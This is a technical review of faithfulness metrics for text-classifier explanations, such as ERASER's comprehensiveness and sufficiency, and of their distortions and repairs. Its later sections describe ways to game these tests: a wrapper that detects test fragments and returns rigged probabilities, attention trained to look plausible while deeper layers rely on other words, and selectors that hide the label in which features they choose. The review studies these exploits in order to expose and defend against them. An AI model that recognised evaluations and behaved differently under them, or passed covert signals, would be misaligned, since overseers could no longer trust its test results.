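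FRESH's guarantee is also narrow. It applies only to the new classifier, so the method replaces the classifier trained on full texts instead of explaining it. As its developers acknowledge, the method also can't readily show why the selector chose a passage or how the new classifier used it.

Extract-then-predict models should still be tested despite this guarantee. It would have been useful for ERASER's tables to include accuracy when predicting from only the unselected words.

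### One name, several formulas

Researchers still use comprehensiveness and sufficiency, usually citing DeYoung and colleagues, but they no longer always calculate the same quantities under those names. Sarpong and Commey warn that faithfulness in general is measured in "several inequivalent ways".

Some of the changes are to how many tokens are removed. Tropeano and colleagues tested whether cutting out parts of a large language model makes its explanations less faithful. They kept the AOPC formula but used the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of tokens. They also scored the words of the prompt, so a deletion can remove part of the instructions. *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (2026) defines both measures for a single percentage of tokens, ranked by attention.

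*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) changes the scale by dividing each fall in probability by the original probability. If the probability drops from 0.50 to 0.20, ERASER's comprehensiveness is 0.30 and this version is 60%. The paper's baseline model scored 56.73% on this measure when sorting bank customers' questions into 77 categories, which looks very high next to ERASER's numbers, but the scales differ. A measure could also ignore probabilities and record only whether the predicted label changes. If sufficiency then counted 1 for a label that stays the same, higher would be better, whereas lower is better in ERASER.

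The choice of label matters even more. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) uses the probability of the correct label instead of the predicted one. This gives the same score when the classifier is right. But when a classifier with two labels is wrong, any drop in the predicted label's probability raises the correct label's probability by the same amount, so the score changes sign and a faithful explanation of the mistake looks unfaithful.

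The table applies several of these possible definitions to the invented 200-token review, adding falls of 0.57 at 30% and 0.59 at 40%. Every row uses the same explanation and classifier.

| How comprehensiveness is calculated | Score |
|---|---|
| ERASER's AOPC | 0.31 |
| AOPC with steps of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% | 0.45 |
| Top 20% only | 0.54 |
| Top 20% only, divided by the original probability | 0.60 |
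| Share of ERASER's five steps at which the label changes | 0.60 |
| Top 20% only, for the correct label, if the classifier was wrong | −0.54 |

There are also different ways to remove a token. Zaidan and colleagues had already noted that deleting words leaves ungrammatical sentences, and suggested masking them instead for models that use more than single words. Eggen and colleagues use a mask. They also rank tokens by the absolute size of their scores, so a word that counts strongly against the label, like "tired", can be among the first removed. Removing it would lower comprehensiveness even if the explanation had described the word's effect correctly. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* adds "soft" versions of both measures, which randomly blank out parts of each token's vector instead of removing whole tokens. The token's importance score determines how much is blanked out.

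Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the researchers used the same label, scale, shares of tokens and method of removal. A paper's wording can also mislead readers about which measure is which. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) test explanations by their single top-ranked token. Their formulas for the two measures match ERASER's, but their text swaps the two, describing sufficiency as the result of removing that token and comprehensiveness as the result of removing everything else.

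## Do highlights that match human ones also score as faithful?

In 2020, DeYoung and colleagues evaluated three common sources of token scores on ERASER's measures: attention weights, gradients and LIME. They trained one classifier for each dataset and applied all three methods to it, plus random rankings for comparison. Differences between methods on the same dataset therefore come from the explanations.

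In each cell of the table, the first number is AUPRC, which measures agreement with human rationales, and the second is comprehensiveness. Classifier performance is given as accuracy for CoS-E and F1 for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Classifier's performance | Attention | Gradients | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.429 | 0.506 / −0.002 | 0.016 / 0.046 | 0.014 / 0.006 | 0.014 / −0.001 |
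| BoolQ | 0.471 | 0.525 / 0.010 | 0.072 / 0.024 | 0.073 / 0.028 | 0.074 / 0.000 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.970 | 0.417 / 0.129 | 0.385 / 0.142 | 0.280 / 0.187 | 0.259 / 0.058 |
| FEVER | 0.870 | 0.235 / 0.037 | 0.232 / 0.059 | 0.291 / 0.212 | 0.244 / 0.034 |
| MultiRC | 0.655 | 0.244 / 0.036 | 0.224 / 0.077 | 0.208 / 0.213 | 0.186 / 0.029 |
| CoS-E | 0.487 | 0.606 / 0.080 | 0.585 / 0.124 | 0.544 / 0.223 | 0.594 / 0.072 |
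| e-SNLI | 0.960 | 0.395 / 0.105 | 0.416 / 0.180 | 0.513 / 0.437 | 0.357 / 0.081 |

On Movie Reviews, attention matched human highlights best, with an AUPRC of 0.417 against 0.280 for LIME. But it scored lower than LIME on comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness, at 0.129 against 0.187.

DeYoung and colleagues drew two conclusions from the table. The first is that gradients and LIME give more comprehensive rationales than attention, which holds on all seven datasets. LIME has the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores on six of them, and gradients are ahead on Evidence Inference. However, LIME has an advantage because it relies on deleting words, as the measures do.

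Their second conclusion, that attention agrees better with human rationales, holds on only five datasets. On FEVER and e-SNLI, LIME comes first on both AUPRC and comprehensiveness, so scoring well on one doesn't require scoring worse on the other. Random scores also do surprisingly well, beating attention on FEVER and both gradients and LIME on CoS-E.

Attention's two largest leads look suspicious. On Evidence Inference, its AUPRC is 36 times that of a random ranking, yet deleting its top-ranked tokens affected the classifier no more than deleting random ones. This could mean that attention found the medical evidence and the classifier ignored it. A duller possibility is that attention gave nearly every token the same weight. The precision-recall curve would then have only two points, a precision of 1 at zero recall (by convention) and a precision of 0.014 at full recall. The area under a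 straight line between them is

(1 + 0.014) / 2 = 0.507

and attention scored 0.506. The same sum for BoolQ gives 0.537, and attention scored 0.525. Equal weights would also explain why attention's comprehensiveness was close to random on both datasets. The published scores can't confirm this, but without these two datasets, attention leads gradients by only 0.02 to 0.03 on the remaining three. Given how unevenly people mark rationales, gaps that small mean little.

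### Weak classifiers leave little to measure

Comprehensiveness ranged from 0.081 to 0.437 on e-SNLI, but only from 0.000 to 0.028 on BoolQ. DeYoung and colleagues noticed that methods tend to differ only marginally when the classifier performs poorly, as it did on BoolQ and Evidence Inference.

A likely reason is that weak classifiers often give their predicted label a low probability, which limits how high comprehensiveness can go. If a three-label classifier gives its predicted label a probability of 0.40 with the full text and 0.33 with an empty text, removing all the evidence lowers the probability by only 0.07. When the range is this narrow, noise can easily reverse the order of good and bad explanations.

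The spread of comprehensiveness scores depends more on the classifier's confidence than on its accuracy. The CoS-E classifier picked the right answer less than half the time, but its comprehensiveness scores still ranged from 0.072 to 0.223, presumably because it was often confident and wrong. Low confidence doesn't narrow the range of sufficiency scores in the same way. On BoolQ they ranged from −0.154 for LIME to 0.031 for gradients, because an unsure classifier has little confidence to lose but can gain a lot when it sees only the words that favour its label.

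### Scoring the human rationales themselves

Researchers who compare explanations with human rationales treat the human ones as the standard. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) tested how well human rationales score on the faithfulness measures. They used four ERASER datasets, plus film-review sentences (SST) and Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks (WikiAttack). They trained four kinds of classifier on each dataset: logistic regression, a random forest (which combines many decision trees), a recurrent network and RoBERTa, a successor to BERT.

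Carton and colleagues subtract the fall in probability from 1, so a *higher* sufficiency is better in their results. They count any rise in probability as a fall of zero.

RoBERTa was the most accurate classifier on every dataset. Yet on five of the six datasets, human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or the random forest. They were more comprehensive for RoBERTa, scoring 0.3 to 0.5, compared with close to zero for the two simpler classifiers.

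It would be a mistake to conclude that the simpler classifiers reason more like people. Both measures depend on how far a classifier's confidence can move at all, which Carton and colleagues call the null difference: the probability of the predicted label for the full text minus its probability for an empty text. They use it to put both measures on a common scale. Leaving aside the rules that keep scores between 0 and 1, their definitions amount to

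normalised sufficiency = (p_rationale − p_empty) / (p_full − p_empty)

normalised comprehensiveness = (p_full − p_rest) / (p_full − p_empty)

where p_rest is the probability when the classifier sees everything except the rationale. An invented example shows the effect for the same review and the same human rationale.

| | Unsure classifier | Confident classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.60 | 0.98 |
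| Rationale only | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Everything except the rationale | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Empty text | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sufficiency | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Normalised sufficiency | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Normalised comprehensiveness | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The unsure classifier has the higher sufficiency only because nothing changes its output much. After normalisation, the confident classifier gets more from the rationale. The pattern across the six datasets looks like this example, but Carton and colleagues applied the correction mainly to RoBERTa, so it is unclear how much of the gap between classifiers the correction would remove.

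Normalisation changed some conclusions for RoBERTa. In WikiAttack, annotators highlighted personal attacks, so a harmless comment has little or nothing marked. These nearly empty rationales had high sufficiency because the classifier predicts "no attack" by default, even for an empty text. After normalisation, they appeared barely more informative than no rationale. In FEVER, rationales had seemed more comprehensive for refuted claims than for supported ones, but normalisation removed most of that difference. A similar difference between negative and positive film reviews remained, so the classifier's default label can't explain it.

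Other low scores occur because the annotators left out necessary text. In one FEVER example, they marked an album's release date but not its title, and the sufficiency was 0.005. Without the title, a reader can't tell which album the date belongs to.

The cause is less obvious in an e-SNLI example. One sentence says a man "sits" on a couch, the other has him "laying" on it, and annotators marked only those two words. Sufficiency was 0.002, which Carton and colleagues attribute to the classifier not learning that the two words conflict. But comprehensiveness was 0.999, so deleting the words removed almost all of the classifier's confidence in its prediction. The classifier evidently did use them, but it also needed the surrounding words that show both sentences are about the same man.

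Sufficiency also did not reliably predict whether RoBERTa would still classify a text correctly. When RoBERTa was given only the human rationales, its accuracy rose on MultiRC, where sufficiency was 0.85, but fell on SST, where sufficiency was almost the same. Training a new RoBERTa on rationales alone improved accuracy on rationale-only inputs for four of the six datasets. On three of those, it did better than a classifier trained and tested on full texts. Human rationales therefore often contain the evidence for the label, even when an existing classifier's response to them doesn't score as faithful.

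In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) compared human rationales with highlights chosen by language models. They asked four open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 and Mistral, to classify a text and, if the answer was right, to pick out the words that supported it. On English film-review sentences, agreement between the models' highlights and people's was mostly moderate (κ between 0.4 and 0.6). On news articles about forced labour, κ was as low as 0.12 for one of the indicators the models had to detect.

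Brandl and Eberle then masked the highlighted words and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell relative to the alternative. The models' own highlights were at least as faithful as the human ones, most clearly over the first 10% of words masked. Gradient-based scores did worse, partly because they often ranked the start-of-text marker above the text itself. This second comparison is uneven because the researchers searched for the masking order that lowered the probability fastest for human and model highlights, but followed the order of the scores for gradient methods. When they masked the models' highlights in random order, the effect was weaker.

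### Training classifiers to agree with people

If a classifier relied on the words people mark, a faithful explanation of it would also be plausible. Many researchers have tried to train such classifiers, usually by minimising

classification error + λ × mismatch between token scores and human rationales

DeYoung and colleagues tested extract-then-predict models on e-SNLI. Training Lei and colleagues' model on human rationales raised its token F1, which measures overlap with those rationales, from 0.379 to 0.692, and its classification F1 from 0.903 to 0.917. Another model matched the human rationales slightly better, with a token F1 of 0.701, but its classification F1 was only 0.733.

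Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested whether this training changes what a classifier relies on or only what one explanation method shows. They trained a RoBERTa-type classifier on film-review sentences, with one explanation method's scores in the loss. Then they explained the classifier with several methods not used in training. If the classifier had learned to rely on the human-marked words, those methods should also have scored these words higher.

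The table shows agreement with human rationales on the film-review sentences, where a random order scores 50 and a perfect one scores 100. Attention refers to the weights in the top layer. Rollout combines attention across all layers, and DecompX tracks each token's contribution through the network. The last column shows classification F1 on ERASER's Movie Reviews, which the classifiers had not trained on. All figures are averages, and each F1 score is averaged over 15 training runs.

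| Training | Attention | Rollout | Gradient × input | DecompX | F1 on Movie Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human rationales | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 57.5 | 91.0 |
| Attention guided | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 57.8 | 93.1 |
| Attention guided, match enforced | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 56.8 | 90.6 |
| Rollout guided | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 57.4 | 92.7 |
| Rollout guided, match enforced | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 81.3 | 89.6 |

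Guiding attention more than doubled its agreement with human highlights and left the other scores in the table almost unchanged. When checked layer by layer, agreement had improved only in the top layer. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the classifier satisfied the extra loss term there and continued to use other words in the layers below. This is a milder, unintentional form of the deception that Pruthi and colleagues had produced on purpose.

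Rollout covers all the layers and is harder to satisfy in this way, so ordinary training mostly failed to bring it closer to the human rationales. Ferreira and colleagues then made a close match a condition of training. Under this condition, the explanations from every method moved towards the human rationales, which suggests that the classifier had come to rely more on the marked words. But its F1 fell from 94.4 to 91.1 on sentences like those it had trained on, and also fell on reviews from other sources. The version that seemed to rely more on the marked words therefore classified worse than the version that showed little sign of doing so. The experiments cover only one type of model and one task, and the other explanation methods could all be wrong in the same way.

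In *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024) trained a classifier without using any explanation method. They rewarded it for scoring a human rationale above random words from the same text, and applied LIME only after training. They argue that pursuing plausibility this way is justified because it changes the classifier's decisions instead of teaching an explainer to be convincing.

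Across nine combinations of model and dataset, AUPRC rose in all nine, though by less than 1.5 percentage points in seven. Sufficiency improved in seven and comprehensiveness fell in six. For one small BERT-type model on hate speech, for example:

- AUPRC rose by 1.1 points and accuracy fell by 0.8.
- Sufficiency improved by 0.25.
- Comprehensiveness fell by 0.03.

The gain in sufficiency doesn't necessarily mean better explanations. Training on many short fragments probably makes the classifier more confident about fragments in general, and sufficiency tests it on fragments. The researchers also picked the nine models by hand from plots of test results, which makes the gains look a little better than they would on new data. In Resck and colleagues' comparison, their method had a higher AUPRC than one that trains BERT's attention on human rationales (73.0 against 72.0), but lower comprehensiveness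 (0.40 against 0.53).

Another approach is to train the explanation and leave the classifier unchanged. In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) trained a small network to turn BERT's attention weights into highlights like those made by people and, for two of the three tasks, by a language model. On tasks it had not been trained on, the network's F1 against human rationales was between 0.398 and 0.473, higher than any existing method in the comparison. Mihaila did not test faithfulness, arguing that deleting words produces unnatural texts and that agreement with people is a more principled standard. But BERT itself did not change, so the higher scores can't mean that it had begun to rely on the words people mark. The network resembles Jacovi and Goldberg's program that imitates human explanations, except that the network's input comes from inside the classifier.

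### Does sufficiency identify useful rationales?

Human rationales are expensive, so it would help to identify the useful ones before training. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability*, tested whether sufficiency could identify these. They had 128,649 pathology reports, each labelled with one of 69 sites where a cancer began, and 99,125 passages that specialists had marked as evidence for the site. They added the passages to the training data as separate short texts, and compared this with adding the same number of new reports.

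| Training data | Accuracy | F1, averaged over cancer sites |
|---|---|---|
| 87,252 reports | 0.885 | 0.567 |
| Reports and all 96,679 training rationales | 0.888 | 0.571 |
| Reports and the 94,176 rationales with sufficiency above 0.2 | 0.890 | 0.586 |
| Reports and the 80,950 rationales with sufficiency above 0.817 | 0.888 | 0.580 |
| Reports and 96,679 further reports | 0.903 | 0.611 |

Higher sufficiency is better here, as in Carton and colleagues' version. Removing the least sufficient rationales helped a little, but a stricter threshold helped less. With a second model, the stricter threshold gave a lower F1 than using all the rationales. Extra reports were the best addition for both models.

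Metzner and colleagues also trained the first model on the rationales alone, which covered only about 4% of a report, and it reached an accuracy of 0.801. When they trained it on the reports with the rationales removed, it reached 0.881, almost as high as with full reports. Zaidan and colleagues found much the same with film reviews in 2007.

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens published a broader test, *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, in November 2025. They used four models of similar size (BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo) and 14 tasks drawn from six datasets, some of which had several versions. They calculated sufficiency as ERASER does, so lower scores are again better. They reasoned that if a low score means a rationale is informative, training a model's attention on such rationales should help it classify.

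The training had mixed results. Averaged over three runs, it improved F1 on 6 of the 14 tasks for BERT and GPT-Neo, 7 for Pythia and 8 for ModernBERT. The best reported result was a 14% rise in F1 for BERT when detecting arguments on topics it had not seen.

Sufficiency did not predict which datasets would gain most. For BERT, gains tended to be larger on datasets with better sufficiency (a correlation of −0.49), but with only six datasets this could easily be chance (p = 0.33). The other models showed a weak relation or none. Within the argument task, BERT's accuracy was 62 percentage points higher on the tenth of texts with the worst sufficiency than on the tenth with the best. The gap was similar for GPT-Neo, small for Pythia and almost absent for ModernBERT. Kamp and colleagues had expected the opposite, that models would do best on texts whose rationales were nearly enough on their own.

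They conclude that sufficiency reflects the influence of the words outside the rationale, and suggest calling it "contextual impact". But part of the pattern may be arithmetic. Their worked example uses the probability of the correct label, whereas ERASER uses that of the predicted label. When a model with two labels gets a text wrong, it has given the correct label a probability below 0.5, so that probability must fall by less than 0.5. If they used the correct label throughout, large falls would be possible only for texts that the model gets right, and correct predictions would fill the worst-scoring tenth whatever the rationales were like.

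This doesn't affect the comparison across datasets, which showed no reliable link between sufficiency and the benefit of training. There was no strong reason to expect one, because sufficiency measures how an already trained classifier responds to a rationale. If the classifier can already predict well from those words alone, training it to attend to them may not improve it.

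## Can deletion tests mislead, or be gamed?

ERASER's faithfulness measures run a classifier on texts that nobody would write. Without "wonderful" and "moved", the earlier invented review becomes "The plot is tired, but the acting is and the ending me", and the probability of "positive" drops from 0.90 to 0.30. The drop may come partly from the missing praise and partly from the broken sentence, because the classifier was trained on complete reviews and never learned how to respond to one like this.

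A text with words deleted is an out-of-distribution input, and this can distort the scores in either direction. If deleting any words at all lowers a classifier's confidence, comprehensiveness comes out too high. If its confidence stays high whatever is missing, comprehensiveness comes out too low and almost any highlight gets a good sufficiency score.

### Confident about a single word

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, showed how confident a model can remain as words are deleted. They repeatedly removed the least important remaining word from an input, as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. Their neural models, which predate BERT, answered questions about a passage or a picture, or decided whether a second sentence follows from a first. They removed words only from the question or the second sentence.

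The model correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. When only the word "did" remained, it gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. ERASER's formula gives "did" a sufficiency of 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, an excellent score.

In another case, the first sentence described a man and a woman dancing in the street, and the second described two men doing so. The model predicted a contradiction with a confidence of 0.977. It still predicted a contradiction, with a confidence of 0.706, when the second sentence was cut to "dancing", although that word does not contradict the first sentence.

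These cases were typical. The shortened inputs averaged 1.5 words for sentence pairs and 2.3 for questions about passages or pictures. People could no longer do the tasks well, with their F1 on passage questions falling from 81 to 32 and their accuracy on picture questions falling from 76% to 41%. When people were asked to choose between a shortened passage question and a random selection of the same number of words, they split almost evenly. Feng and colleagues report similar results for sentiment classifiers.

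Strange inputs explain only part of this. The first word removed from "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" was "Broncos", even though the passage mentioned two teams that practised in different places. The question was still complete before that removal, so the model really wasn't relying on the team's name. But the last remaining words don't necessarily explain the answer. Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, since models are never trained to lower their confidence when the input is nonsense.

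They therefore trained the models further, rewarding them for being unsure about the shortened inputs. A question that had been cut to "did" was now cut only to "spend Astor money on?", and the average shortened question about a passage grew from 2.3 words to 5.0. Accuracy on normal questions did not fall. The extra training helps someone building a model, but it changes the model, a drawback most of the other repairs share.

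### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They worked with images:

1. Use an explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

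The better the ranking, the more accuracy should fall. Blank patches can't surprise the new network, because it has seen them throughout training.

Retraining had a large effect. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, an ordinary network had an accuracy of 76.68%. When Hooker and colleagues blanked out 90% of the pixels at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A network trained on such images reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information needed to recognise the object, and the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on images like these.

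They also built a small artificial dataset in which only 4 of 16 features carried information, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, putting the useless ones first. Accuracy fell quickly as features were removed in that order, as if the ranking were good. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed level until the useless features were gone.

The main drawback of ROAR is that it tests a different model from the one that produced the explanations. If we delete "Posting" from every message and retrain the newsgroup classifier that relied on it, the new classifier may do just as well by using other words. ROAR would then suggest that "Posting" didn't matter, even though the original classifier depended on it. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the model changes and that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone. They reply that if accuracy does fall, the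 removed pixels very probably mattered to the original model too.

Retraining the network on altered data also takes a lot of computation. Comparing 18 methods required 540 altered training and test sets, and the resulting score is for a method across a whole dataset, not for a single explanation. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels, which are an extra clue to the label. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that the test is persistently biased towards blurry heat maps.

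### Training on masked text

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, train the classifier on texts with missing tokens so that it has already seen such texts when it is tested. For each training text, they add a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets, and raised accuracy on texts with missing tokens by up to 22.9 points.

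The table shows the comprehensiveness of LIME and integrated gradients explanations for BERT classifiers with and without this training. Here LIME hides words by blocking the network's attention to them.

| Dataset | LIME, ordinary training | LIME, trained on masked text | Integrated gradients, ordinary training | Integrated gradients, trained on masked text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (the sentence pairs in e-SNLI) | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
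| BoolQ | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| FEVER | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| MultiRC | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

Nine of the ten scores fell, several by about a third, so a good part of the original scores seems to have come from how ordinary classifiers react to gaps in the text.

Hase and colleagues nevertheless reject the usual description of the problem. They argue that when words are deleted from a single trained model's input, the deletion is clearly what caused any drop in confidence. In their view, asking what the model would have done if it had been trained on such texts means asking about a different model. They object instead that the scores are "socially misaligned". People expect a highlight to reflect what the model learned from data, but the model's response to unfamiliar inputs also depends on things like its random starting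 weights.

They illustrate this with a BERT model that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To measure a word's importance, we replace it with a mask and subtract the new probability from the old one. The model never learned a label for the mask, so its prediction for the mask depends largely on its initial weights and training settings. Every word's importance score is calculated using that prediction.

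They are right about the cause, but deletion both removes evidence and produces a strange text, and a user who wants to know what the classifier relied on needs to separate the two effects. Training on masked text helps, and unlike with ROAR, one can deploy the resulting classifier and test individual explanations of it. Masked training doesn't help an auditor who has to examine a classifier already in use.

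For that situation, Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words by measuring how much accuracy an ordinary classifier lost with each. Replacing words with BERT's mask token and blocking attention to them reduced accuracy least. Deleting words, as ERASER does, lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on film-review sentences by up to 4.7 points more than blocking attention did. Choosing a different removal method can therefore avoid some of the distortion without retraining.

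### Removing part of a word

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, proposed the "soft" measures mentioned earlier, which erase part of each token's vector instead of the whole token. Suppose "wonderful" has a score of 0.8, "the" has a score of 0.05, and each vector contains 768 numbers. Their version of comprehensiveness zeroes about 614 of the numbers for "wonderful" and about 38 for "the", while their version of sufficiency keeps that many and zeroes the rest. These measures don't require choosing how many words to highlight, and they take into account the size of the scores as well as their order.

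The measures were compared by how often each one scored a real explanation above a random one for the same text, averaged over five sources of token scores and four datasets.

| Measure | Whole tokens removed | Parts of vectors removed |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.394 | 0.529 |
| Sufficiency | 0.349 | 0.462 |

Partial removal did better, but random guessing would score 0.5, and three of the four figures are below that, perhaps because this test counts ties as failures. Even so, a measure that scores a real explanation above a random one only about half the time is a weak guide to the quality of any single explanation. The vectors are also unnatural, since no word in the vocabulary has one with four fifths of its numbers missing.

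Partial removal also introduced a new way to score well without singling out any tokens. If a method gives every token an importance of 1, the sufficiency test keeps the whole text and the comprehensiveness test erases all of it, so both scores are perfect.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, identified a milder form of this problem in comparisons between methods. Their version of the test keeps or erases each word's whole vector at random, and the word's score is the probability of keeping it. A method that gives higher scores on average keeps more of the text, and its sufficiency may improve for that reason alone.

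Their solution is to raise every score to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a fixed target π:

(s₁^α + s₂^α + … + s_m^α) / m = π

Suppose method A gives four words the scores 0.81, 0.64, 0.36 and 0.09, and method B gives them 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. Both rank the words in the same order, but A would keep 47.5% of them on average and B would keep 65%. With π set to 0.65, α is 0.5 for A and 1 for B, which makes A's scores identical to B's, so the two methods get the same result.

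Huang and Chan tested this on Llama and Mistral models, which generate text. They recommend repeating the calculation for many values of π, because a method can do well when few words remain and badly when many do. The correction makes comparisons fairer, but the inputs are still just as strange. Huang and Chan mention that erasing part of a text can shift the output more than erasing all of it, and lost evidence alone would hardly explain that.

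### Fluent replacements

Another approach is to fill the gaps with ordinary words. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) replaced LIME's random deletions with rewrites by a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The language model was instructed to write 20 versions of a text, and in each to keep certain words unchanged and fill the remaining places with fluent text. Half the versions were meant to preserve the classifier's label and half to change it.

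Mihaila and colleagues used the rewriting to produce explanations, not to score them. They evaluated the explanations only by their overlap with human rationales, so the test doesn't show that the explanations became more faithful. On film-review sentences, their method ranked a word that people had marked above an unmarked one about 68% of the time, compared with 67% for integrated gradients. The test used 150 correctly classified texts from three datasets.

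Fluent replacements would also complicate an erasure test, because a new word has its own meaning. If "dull" replaces "wonderful", the fall in confidence measures the effect of "dull" as well as the loss of "wonderful". If "great" replaces it, confidence may not fall. If a language model generates the replacements to fit a chosen label, the result also depends on which words that model associates with the label.

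One of the five removal methods that Hase and colleagues compared averaged the classifier's predictions over replacement words proposed by a language model. With this method, the classifier regularly lost over 10 points more accuracy than with the best one. A plausible replacement can change what a sentence says, which may be why it did more harm than a visible gap.

### A classifier that recognises the test

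All these repairs address accidental distortions, but people can also raise ERASER's scores on purpose. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2024) raised the scores dramatically while leaving the highlights and the classifier's predictions on normal texts almost unchanged.

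Their method depends on the fact that fragments are easy to recognise. They trained a second BERT model, the detector, to sort inputs into these kinds:

- a whole text;
- only the highlighted words from a text that the classifier had given a particular label;
- everything except the highlighted words from such a text.

The last two kinds each have one version per label. With |Y| labels, the detector chooses among 2|Y| + 1 possibilities, which makes five for film reviews. Its training data is easy to produce, because each original text yields three examples: the whole text, its highlights and the remainder.

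A wrapper around the classifier then uses the detector's output to determine which prediction to return. For whole texts, it returns the original classifier's prediction. When the input is only part of a positive review, it returns a probability for "positive" of 1 for the highlighted words and 0 for the remainder.

Hsia and colleagues use the review "I like this movie. The acting is great." as an example, with "like", "acting", "is" and "great" highlighted. They reverse ERASER's sign for sufficiency, so higher is better for both measures in this table.

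| | Original classifier | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "positive" for the whole review | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| For the highlighted words only | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| For the remainder, "I this movie. The" | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Sufficiency, sign reversed | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Sum of the two scores | 0.4 | 1.0 |

No classifier could do better on this review. If we write c for the probability with the whole text, p_kept for the highlighted words and p_rest for the remainder, the sum is

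(c − p_rest) + (p_kept − c) = p_kept − p_rest

Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the sum is at most 1 − 0 = 1. The original confidence c determines only how this maximum is split between the measures, with at most c for comprehensiveness and at most 1 − c for sufficiency.

Since c cancels out, the sum depends only on the classifier's outputs for two fragments. Users never enter such fragments, so the classifier's developer can set those outputs freely without anyone noticing a difference in normal use.

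The experiment used five of ERASER's datasets and highlighted the top 10% of tokens. These are the results for Movie Reviews, again with the sign of sufficiency reversed.

| Source of highlights | Comprehensiveness | With the wrapper | Sufficiency | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
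| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.06 | 0.12 |

With the wrapper, random highlights scored 0.65 on comprehensiveness, well above the 0.38 for LIME without it. (The paper prints the same figures for random highlights on BoolQ, which is probably a copying error. Its chart of the classifier's confidence on Movie Reviews implies a rise at least as large.) Sufficiency had much less room to improve, because the classifier was already very confident about whole reviews, so 1 − c was small.

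The classifier's F1 stayed at 92.4 on Movie Reviews and fell by at most 1.5 points on the other datasets. The detector recognised 99% of whole texts on average. Its lower accuracy on fragments is the main reason the scores fell short of the maximum. With LIME on BoolQ, where the detector was right 99.8% of the time, the two scores added up to 1.00.

Training a classifier on masked text teaches it to handle fragments sensibly, but it would not prevent this exploit, because a detector can still distinguish a fragment from a whole review. Hsia and colleagues suggest that the exploit may fail when altered texts look like ordinary ones, so replacing deleted words with fluent text might be a better defence.

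### A separate evaluator

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) introduced the EVAL-X measure for extract-then-predict models, whose selectors can encode the label in their choice of input features. In the paper's most striking example, a model recognised handwritten digits with 96% accuracy from a single selected pixel, because the pixel's position conveyed the digit to the predictor.

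EVAL-X uses an independent model, the evaluator, to check whether the selected features contain real evidence. The evaluator trains to predict the correct label from inputs in which each feature is hidden with a probability of one half, so it learns to predict from any subset of features. It never trains with the selector, so it cannot learn a private code. If a model is accurate with its own selections but the evaluator is not, the selections probably carried a code. Jethani and colleagues point out that ROAR lacks this protection because it trains a new model on the selector's output, and that model can learn the code too.

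The evaluator was also trained on many masked inputs, so fragments are not out-of-distribution for it. But Hase and colleagues object that its scores may not reflect how faithful an explanation is to the classifier that made the prediction, because the evaluator is a different model.

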